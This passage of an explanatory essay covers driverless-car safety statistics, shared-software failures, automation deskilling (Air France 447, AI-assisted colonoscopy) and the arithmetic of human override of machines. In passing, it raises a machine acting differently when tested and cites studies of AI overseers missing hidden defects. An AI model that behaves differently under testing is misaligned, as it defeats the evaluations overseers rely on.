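The Austin result means little, because it rests on two crashes in not much more than half a million miles.

The figures of 95% and 68% differ mainly because they cover different crashes. Waymo's 95% is for crashes with a serious injury or a death, while the 68% from IIHS includes crashes as minor as a dented door, provided somebody would report them. The cars' advantage grows with the severity of the crash, partly because they rarely run into anything. They hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers hit them from behind only 40% less often.

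Empty cars also explain part of the difference, but not most of it. Of the 64 Waymo cars in these crashes, 31 had nobody inside to be hurt, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one person in it. However, airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo itself reports 82% fewer crashes that set one off.

Both studies found almost the same overall percentage reduction in injury crashes, but the agreement is inexact because the underlying rates are far apart. Waymo's researchers found 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for the cars, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.49 and 0.28. Waymo's researchers counted every alleged injury and added an allowance for unreported crashes by human drivers. Teoh and colleagues excluded minor incidents for both humans and the cars.

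The size of Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's researchers estimate that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues used. Correcting 1.27 for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues took the average for the whole built-up area, while Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the crowded streets where the taxis work. That weighting is reasonable. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have about 64% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers, instead of 90% fewer.

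Teoh and colleagues warn that a car is not "safe" simply because it beats the average driver, as that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The average is still the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit the cars, because it includes the drivers they would replace.

None of this evidence covers other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a former competitor, but Cruise did not publish its mileage, so outsiders could not calculate its crash rate. No national rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive. Tesla redacts the descriptions of its crashes, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). China's government publishes no crash data, although the Chinese service Apollo Go has announced 118 million driverless miles. A regulator could easily fix this by making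 mileage reports a condition of every permit.

### What the averages leave out

Understanding AI also reviewed Waymo's 78 most serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, those that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When a Waymo made a mistake, it had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. One car in Arizona ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes.

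In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. A little over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

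This crash does not appear in Waymo's comparison, which excludes freeways and counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. Police records also omit cars that caused a collision without being part of it, so the contact rule applies equally to driverless cars and human drivers. But if driverless cars stop in strange places more often than people do, the rule leaves out more of the harm they cause.

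The exclusion of freeways matters more. Waymo's researchers say the cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and the cars that Teoh and colleagues studied did not use freeways at all. The cars' excellent record therefore comes from ordinary streets and is not evidence that they are safe on freeways, where they kept driving into work zones.

### How many miles without a death

Neither comparison gives a separate result for deaths, because road deaths are rare per mile driven. Waymo's researchers say they do not yet have enough miles of driving data to report such a result.

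Researchers can calculate how many miles a fleet would need to drive by assuming that deaths happen independently of one another at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches about 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a death, researchers can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below 3/n, called the 95% upper bound.

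Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09, times 100 million). A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to go that far. Waymo's taxis now cover more than 4 million miles a week and could drive the same distance in about 16 months.

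At 271.3 million miles, Waymo would be almost there if nobody had died. But at least two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars by the end of June 2026:

- On January 19, 2025, a car travelling at about 95 miles an hour ran into stopped vehicles in San Francisco, killing one person. One of the vehicles was an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
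- On September 14, 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and had given way to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove off, as Boing Boing (2025) reported.

With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3. The upper bound rises from 1.1 to 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate, and Waymo would need to drive about 580 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to bring it down to 1.09. The best estimate, 0.7, is still below the human rate, but with only two deaths, chance could have made it too high or too low.

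Both deaths should count toward Waymo's rate, even though neither account suggests that the Waymo did anything wrong. The human rate also includes deaths in which a blameless driver was hit while waiting at a light. A fair comparison must include such deaths in both rates or exclude them from both, and nobody has a human rate that excludes them.

The figure of 1.09 is also hard to compare with Waymo's record, because it covers all American roads and measures people killed, whereas Waymo's researchers count vehicles in crashes. For a closer comparison, Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, while Waymo's vehicles were in two. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human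 one, chance would still produce two or fewer about 6% of the time, which is slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

A third death followed in August 2026, when a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Counting that crash, Waymo's cars would need about 350 million miles to show that they are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers on such streets. At their present pace they would reach that total around the end of 2026, if nobody else died. A single crash that the cars did nothing to cause can delay that date by months.

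The difference in serious injuries is already clear. The cars had about 3 serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The upper bound for 3 crashes is about 8, which would still be 87% fewer. It is reasonable to expect deaths to follow the same pattern, because speed, drink and inattention cause many of both. That expectation would be wrong if the cars had an unusual fault that rarely did harm but killed people when it did. Driving into a work zone at freeway speed could be such a fault.

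Adding up miles also hides differences between versions of the software. Waymo's researchers combine every version since the service began, because smaller samples would give weaker results. A new version that has run for four weeks has covered perhaps 16 million miles. Even with no deaths in that time, the upper bound on its death rate is still 19 per 100 million miles, many times the human rate. The public therefore relies on the company's own tests to catch anything that has become worse.

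### One fault in every car

The 3/n rule assumes that failures are independent. This is nearly true for human drivers, since one driver falling asleep does not cause others to fall asleep. But driverless cars in one fleet run the same software, so a single fault can make many of them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

Waymo's recalls show that a fault seen in a few cars can be present in thousands. Its June 2026 recall followed 13 cars' entry into closed freeway work zones, allegedly at freeway speeds, according to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver*. The recall covered almost 4,000 cars. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that, according to NHTSA, all of them had the fault.

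*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo announced two more recalls on November 20, 2026. Each appears to cover the whole fleet, then 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, and Waymo had corrected the software before it filed the recall. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, where the cars had been in eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo had no final fix for this fault and kept the cars off freeways.

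Because the cars share software, a company can correct all of them at once, which nobody can do with a city's human drivers. But if a correction doesn't work, it fails in every car. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because they had driven past stopped school buses that had their stop arms out. It said the new software had reached every car by November 17 of that year. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began checking that recall on November 6, 2026, because most of the reported incidents had happened after November 17, 2025.

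In these cases all the cars had the fault, but they met the conditions that triggered it at different times and places. Such a fault causes a few incidents at a time, and a large enough record will include them. A fault that affects every car at once is much harder to find in a record. Something like this seems to have happened in Wuhan in early April 2026, when Apollo Go's taxis stopped all over the city, including on freeways. Understanding AI reports that the stoppage seemed to cause several crashes. An outside event can have a similar effect. Paoletto mentions a power cut in San Francisco that left Waymo's cars standing at intersections.

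Suppose that each of 4,000 cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, about four cars fail every year, and a few years of records are enough to estimate the rate. If a single shared fault causes them all, nothing happens in 999 years out of 1,000, and in the remaining year all 4,000 cars fail together. Both fleets average four failures a year. But the fleet with the shared fault has a 99% chance of going ten years without a failure, so it would look much safer than the other one.

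More driving does not solve this. Running the same software in a thousand cars for a year tests it against that year's events only once, however many miles the cars cover. For a failure that hits every car together, the n in 3/n is closer to the number of calendar years than the number of miles, and nobody has many years of experience with driverless taxis.

### How likely a joint failure would have to be

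A small chance of a joint failure may be worth accepting if the machines save enough lives. The break-even yearly chance is the number of people the machines save each year divided by the number a joint failure would kill. If the actual chance is higher, joint failures would kill more people on average than the machines save.

About 40,000 people a year have died on American roads in recent years. Suppose driverless cars replaced all human drivers in the country and prevented nine in ten of these deaths, saving 36,000 lives a year. The last column below applies the earlier reasoning to years. It shows how long people would need to go without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the chance of one was below break-even.

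| Deaths in a joint failure | Break-even chance per year | Years without a failure needed to show a lower chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 36% | About 7 |
| 10 million | 0.36% | About 830 |
| 8 billion | 4.5 in a million | About 670,000 |

A failure that killed 100,000 people would be among the worst disasters in American history, but the cars would still save more lives than they took unless such failures happened more often than about once every three years. If another machine saved as many lives but could kill everyone on Earth, which cars plausibly could not, a five-in-a-million chance of that each year would be too high.

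These sums are rough because they count every death equally and use only averages. Many people would refuse to risk 100,000 deaths at once, even to save more lives over a period of years. The sums also count human extinction as the loss of 8 billion lives, which leaves out the people who would have lived later. Anyone who counts them will want the risk to be lower still. The machine's risk should also be compared with that of the people it replaces, since people can cause disasters too. A machine that replaced officials likely to start a nuclear war could be worth having even if its own risk were well above five in a million.

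Demanding the 670,000 years of evidence in the last row makes sense only for a machine that could plausibly end the world. Otherwise, someone could demand it of any new machine by imagining a way for it to do so. Taxis have no plausible way to end the world. A taxi can kill only the people in it and near it, and a faulty fleet stops when its cars crash, run out of power or meet a roadblock. A country that adopted the cars gradually would also see them fail together on a small scale, as in Wuhan, before it had enough cars for a large failure. It could then require companies to update a few cars at a time, or to use software from different makers, so that one fault could not reach every car.

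A good safety record can come close to proving that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. It shows how often ordinary failures happen, and other facts about cars limit the harm if many fail at once. Proving the same for freeways will take a few hundred million miles of freeway driving.

A safety record cannot show that a machine is safer than people if there is no limit to the harm its failure could cause, as with one that controls nuclear weapons or can act on computers all over the world. Decades of saving lives would show how much good the machine does in ordinary use, but little about its chance of causing a catastrophe. After 30 years without one, the upper bound on the yearly chance would still be about 10%, more than 20,000 times the break-even figure for human extinction. Even those 30 years would be weak evidence about extinction, because anyone alive to check the record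 would find that it had not happened, however great the danger had been. Test results are also weaker evidence if the machine may act differently when people test it.

The results of such a machine cannot show that it is safe. People would need to know that it physically cannot cause the disaster, or understand it well enough to rule the failure out. Someone can therefore accept driverless taxis because of their crash statistics without having to accept every machine with equally good statistics.

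## How people lose the ability to take over

Waymo's crash record comes from cars with no driver on board, but the safety record of an airliner's autopilot depends partly on the pilots. When the autopilot cannot continue, it hands control to them, and some flights have ended safely only because the pilots knew what to do. Using a machine that needs human backup may make people worse at taking over from it.

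### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), explained how this happens. The article is mainly about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Designers think of the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much of the work as they can.
2. The operator keeps whatever the designers could not automate. Usually this means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
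3. Taking over requires skilled hands to steady the process, and enough knowledge to work out what has gone wrong.
4. People keep these skills by doing the routine work, which the machine now does.
5. The machine usually fails when something unusual is happening, so the person who takes over needs more skill than the routine work ever did.

As the machine improves, its operators get less practice and the work left to them becomes harder. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

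An experienced operator can raise a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few small adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sends the output swinging around the target. After several years of only watching, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner again. This operator also cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy corrections.

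Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reported that people who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over from a machine in an emergency does not have that time to prepare.

In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge saw that the plants depended on manual skills that the next generation of operators would never have a chance to learn.

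### Four ways to lose control

The argument combines several weaknesses that have different causes. A remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes an operator cannot check the machine's decisions, however alert and skilled they are. A computer can consider more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's judgement when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Designers could make the computer decide slowly, by methods that people can follow, but it would then lose some of its benefit.

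Attention also fades. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, people watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its rare double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Bainbridge inferred that nobody can keep watch for unlikely faults on a quiet display, and that automatic alarms have to do it. But somebody must still notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

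Complacency depends more on what people believe about the machine than on how tired they are, so even a well-rested operator can become complacent. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that both experts and novices are prone to it, and that practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias also comes from trusting the machine too much.

Finally, unused skills decay. Operators lose their manual timing, and knowledge they rarely use becomes harder to recall. This usually takes longer than the other changes, so an operator can become complacent within weeks and still be fully able to run the plant.

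### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots in charge.

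| Time (UTC) | What the aircraft did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off, and then the automatic thrust | The co-pilot on the right took the controls and pulled the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | It began climbing steeply | The other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds" and soon asked his colleague several times to descend |
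| 2:10:36 | One speed display recovered. The aircraft was near 37,000 feet and still climbing | The co-pilot flying had lowered the nose, but not enough |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound continuously | He set full thrust and pulled the nose up again |
| 2:11:42 | It was at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute | The captain came back |
| 2:14:28 | It hit the sea | Nobody had identified the stall |

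An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, but the co-pilot kept raising it.

The original fault was minor by comparison. All the speed displays were working again within about a minute, and until then the pilots needed only to keep the nose and engine power near their normal settings. Even without some of its automatic functions, the aircraft would have roughly held its height by itself in moderate turbulence, though it needed small corrections to keep the wings level. Instead, the co-pilot's control movements took it outside the limits of safe flight in less than a minute.

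The warning system then made things worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but it made the readings valid and set the warning off again. At least twice, the co-pilot seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up, which silenced the warning.

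Lack of skill has the strongest support in the findings, though "decay" is not quite the right word, because neither co-pilot had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there. They belonged to the generation Bainbridge had worried about. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, but with only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Long flights add many hours to a pilot's record but little practice. BEA also cites an internal Air France review, which had found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly.

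Automation bias may have played a part. The pilots' screens have crossbars that show where to point the nose. These disappeared when the speed readings became unreliable, then reappeared, and around the time of the stall warning they indicated that the nose should go up. The investigators thought the co-pilot might have followed the crossbars instead of the warning, but could not confirm this because the recorders did not store everything on his screen. He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast, or shared a common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall.

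The crew also lacked information that the computers had. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The pilots had to work out the cause within seconds, amid alarms and a changing list of faults. Better training would have helped, and so would a clear message stating the cause.

Surprise impaired the co-pilots much more than inattention did. They showed little sign of having stopped paying attention. They had changed course to avoid bad weather about two minutes before the autopilot switched off, and they reacted at once when it did.

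BEA did not treat this crew as unusually bad. Other crews who lost their speed readings had also failed to use the proper procedure and had doubted the stall warning, though they did not stray far from their planned path. One accident cannot show how much automation had weakened pilots in general.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a simulated Boeing 747 with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires: keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

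This suggests that Bainbridge was more right about the loss of knowledge than about the loss of manual skill. It also suggests that the weaknesses reinforce each other, since pilots who stop following what the automation is doing get no practice in thinking about it. But the study was small, and nobody had tested the same pilots before they came to rely on automation, so some of them may never have been good at the tasks they failed.

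In a 2016 study of 126 airline pilots, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann found that recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how precisely a pilot could fly an approach by hand. The two studies are compatible, because a pilot can lose some precision and still land safely. Together they give an airline good reason to track how often its pilots have flown by hand lately, as well as their total hours in the cockpit.

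### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Four Polish clinics began using an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021, switching it on for some days and off for others. This let Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues see how doctors who had become used to AI performed without it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They compared roughly three months before the system's introduction with three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each clinic while the doctors got used to it.

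| | Procedures | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

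The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, and slightly more cancers, so any additional growths they missed were probably less dangerous. But there were only 14 cancers in all 1,443 procedures without AI, too few to rule out a change that would matter to patients.

The study was observational, and much else changed at the clinics. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before the clinics introduced the AI to 1,382 afterwards. The later patients were somewhat younger, and more of them were men. Doctors might find fewer adenomas if they are hurried or if their patients have fewer of them.

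Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no figures for how long the doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect what they find. Such figures would have helped to test whether rushing explained the fall in detection. Zhou also thinks that differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustments, and notes that the detection rate was low to begin with; American doctors now have a target of 35%. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

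The detection rate with AI on adds to these doubts. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, one would expect them to do better with it than they had before it arrived. But they found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI, down from 28.4% before it arrived. This smaller drop could be due to chance, but it would also fit a change in the patients or the pace of work. The doctors may also have searched less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

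If AI did cause the fall, it is more likely to have changed how the doctors searched than to have made them forget how to find adenomas. Three months is a short time in a 27-year career, and the doctors were still doing almost half of their procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less motivated and less focused when they had to decide without help. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which people reading breast scans found fewer cancers when they expected computer support. Habits like these may be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

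In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing every part of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. That would be sensible while the AI is working, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had become better at anything else. In their published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said the study was meant to produce hypotheses and asked for trials to test whether the effect was real.

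Later evidence has mostly concerned how doctors perform while using AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that in more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, detection rose with AI for doctors at every skill level. This is good evidence for using AI, but it doesn't show how those doctors would do without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a paper on a Norwegian trial, still describes the evidence on whether AI improves or erodes doctors' skill over time as scarce.

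### Practice, simulators and planted faults

The most direct remedy is to make people do the work themselves now and then. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some operators wanted to. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop them switching the process to manual. Van de Sande and colleagues propose something similar for doctors, with scheduled periods of work or simulation without AI and separate checks on how well each doctor does with and without it.

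If the machine is better than the person, though, practising without it on real patients harms some of them. Suppose that AI does raise detection by 8.1 points, and that a clinic switches it off for one procedure in ten. Doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients out of every 1,000. Suppose also that the practice prevents a six-point fall in their unaided detection rate. That benefit would outweigh the harm only if the AI were out of service for more than about 12% of procedures, and few clinics would accept a machine that unreliable. This calculation leaves out any benefit that practice brings while the AI is on, such as helping doctors notice its errors. Even so, the clinic would do better to have its doctors practise on recorded procedures, where a missed adenoma harms nobody.

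Simulators have the same advantage, and they let people practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage. American airlines have had to use them since 2019 to train pilots to recover from full stalls. The Air France crash shows how such training can fall short. Both co-pilots had practised dealing with unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but the exercise took place at low altitude and without the many messages they received over the Atlantic. When pilots practised stalls, they knew one was coming. BEA therefore recommended regular exercises in handling stalls by hand, including at high altitude.

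Varying the exercises makes them more realistic, but trainers can include only faults they have thought of. Bainbridge therefore argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For example, a pilot who does not know what has failed might first set a safe nose angle and engine power, which would have been enough to keep Air France 447 flying, and then work out the cause.

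Some airports already use planted faults, a form of catch trial, on their security officers. The scanners insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and show the officers whether they spotted the weapons. This works because the planted weapon appears to be a problem with the bag, which gives the officer no reason to distrust the scanner. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. In one experiment, people did worse with a computer's help than without it, because they kept making every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

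Planted faults improve attention more than skill. An officer who spots a fake gun has practised spotting guns, but a pilot who notices a planted warning has not practised recovering from a stall. Holding people responsible for their accuracy may also improve attention. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that it reduced automation bias. Adding a second person to watch the machine is less promising, since people who share a task often put in less effort.

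These remedies help little when the person cannot follow the machine's decisions. A doctor can become very good at finding adenomas by practising without AI and still have no way to judge a recommendation that depends on patterns no doctor can see.

### When a lost skill matters

All this training is expensive, and people who favour the safer machine can reply that losing a skill matters only if the machine can fail where a person would succeed. Hardly anyone worries that calculators have made people slower at long division. If a machine does the job better in every case, including rare and strange ones, forgetting how to do it does people no harm, beyond perhaps hurting their pride and lowering their pay.

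The reply is correct, but supporting it takes more than a good average. Its defenders have to show that the machine's failures occur where people would fail too, or that something other than a person can deal with them. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected in a situation that a well-trained pilot could have handled, so the pilots' skill was worth having. Engineers could also have programmed the computers to hold a safe pitch angle and engine power until the airspeed readings returned, and then this failure would not have required a skilled pilot. But every such improvement makes the remaining failures rarer and less familiar, and so harder to practise.

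A machine can also fail while it seems to be working. The gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors who wait for the AI to mark growths will miss those it does not recognise, and that trainees will never learn to search properly. They are especially worried about serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas. No alarm would sound to make the doctor take over, so a growth the AI missed would be found only if the doctor was still searching.

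If a failure does its damage within seconds, even a skilled person would usually respond too late, so keeping pilots or operators in practice for it would waste their time. Bainbridge thought designers must provide a reliable automatic response to such failures, whatever it costs. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

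## Whether human override prevents more accidents than it causes

A pilot or doctor who has kept every skill can still do harm by overriding a machine that was right. Overseers will reverse some correct decisions, and a wrong reversal can be as deadly as a missed error, but people who argue for human oversight usually point to the errors an overseer would catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats human intervention as both a source of risk and a protection against it.

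### When override reduces errors

Suppose that a machine errs at rate e. A person reviews its decisions, catches and corrects a share c of the errors, and wrongly reverses a share f of the correct decisions. The share of decisions that end up wrong is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without the person it would be e, so override reduces errors only if

e·c > (1 − e)·f

Suppose a machine errs 1% of the time, and a person overseeing it catches half of its errors but wrongly reverses 1% of its correct decisions. In 10,000 decisions, the machine makes 100 errors. The person corrects 50 of them but reverses 99 of the 9,900 correct decisions, which leaves 149 wrong and raises the error rate from 1% to about 1.5%.

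The condition holds exactly when more than half of the person's overrides are right. In the example, only 50 out of 149 are. A hospital could check this by reviewing the cases in which its doctors overrode a machine and finding out, where later tests allow it, whether the doctor or the machine was right.

As a machine improves, the person overseeing it has fewer errors to catch and is more likely to be wrong when overruling it. The table shows how often a person who catches half of the machine's errors can wrongly overrule a correct decision before doing more harm than good.

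| Machine's error rate | Highest tolerable rate of wrong reversals |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

Catching half of the errors also becomes harder to sustain as the machine improves. If each review takes two minutes, a person checking a machine with a 1% error rate spends nearly seven hours for every error caught. At a 0.1% error rate, it takes about 67 hours. Gérard Cachon, an economist of business operations, argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that workers notice this and put in less effort, so employers must pay more for careful checking as the AI gets better.

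### When some errors matter more than others

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If a missed error does harm M and a wrong reversal does harm W, override reduces harm when

e·c·M > (1 − e)·f·W

In the example, override prevents as much harm as it causes when a caught error would have done about twice as much harm as a wrong reversal does (99 divided by 50). It can prevent much more harm than it causes if the person is good at spotting the worst errors. Suppose 10 of the machine's 100 errors would kill a patient and the other 90 would delay treatment by a day. The person catches 9 of the deadly errors and 41 of the others, and each of the 99 wrong reversals also delays treatment by a day.

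| | Deaths | Delays |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10 | 90 |
| Machine with override | 1 | 148 |

There are still 149 errors, but most people would accept 58 more delays to prevent nine deaths. But this result depends on the wrong reversals being harmless. If ten of the 99 wrong reversals killed somebody, override would cause more deaths than it prevented.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures this trade-off with language models as the overseers instead of people. Without a record of how the work was done, the overseers missed 1.4% of flawed work and rejected 39% of correct work. With a detailed record, they missed no flawed work but rejected 60% of correct work. In 1,000 items, half of them flawed, the record would prevent 7 misses and add 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Few machines trusted with safety-critical control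 would be wrong that often, however. If only 1% of the items were flawed, a miss would have to be nearly 1,500 times as harmful.

It is also doubtful that people catch the worst errors first. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they made only generic checks or misread the evidence. Overseers can notice a visible failure whether it is minor or severe, but plausible errors get past them, and there is no reason to expect those errors to be less dangerous.

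### Teams of people and AI

Few experiments report c and f separately, but many compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are directly relevant to override.

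On average, teams of people and AI did better than people working alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary.

The average hides a reversal. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used equally accurate AI in two tasks:

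| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong in 27 cases out of 100 in both tasks, so the difference came from the people. Per 100 cases, they corrected 17 more decisions than they spoiled with the birds, but spoiled 4 more than they corrected with the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, override helps safety least in tasks that machines do better than people, which fits Green's view that officials are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong.

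The experiments are a limited guide to accidents. They were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most had participants choose from fixed options on the researchers' own platforms. Results varied widely between experiments. The scores also measured average performance, so they cannot show whether people caught the errors that would have done the most harm. An organisation can use the better of person and machine only if it knows beforehand which is better.

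The pattern persists with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and pool experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure uses only the 171 results that included the AI working alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain, but the agreement with the earlier analysis makes a large mistake less likely.

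People may do better when they can question the machine. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. Alone, they got 55.5% right and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71%. Together they did better than GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve. In a separate set of experiments, 1,621 people either worked alone or received the AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, those with advice did worse than those without it.

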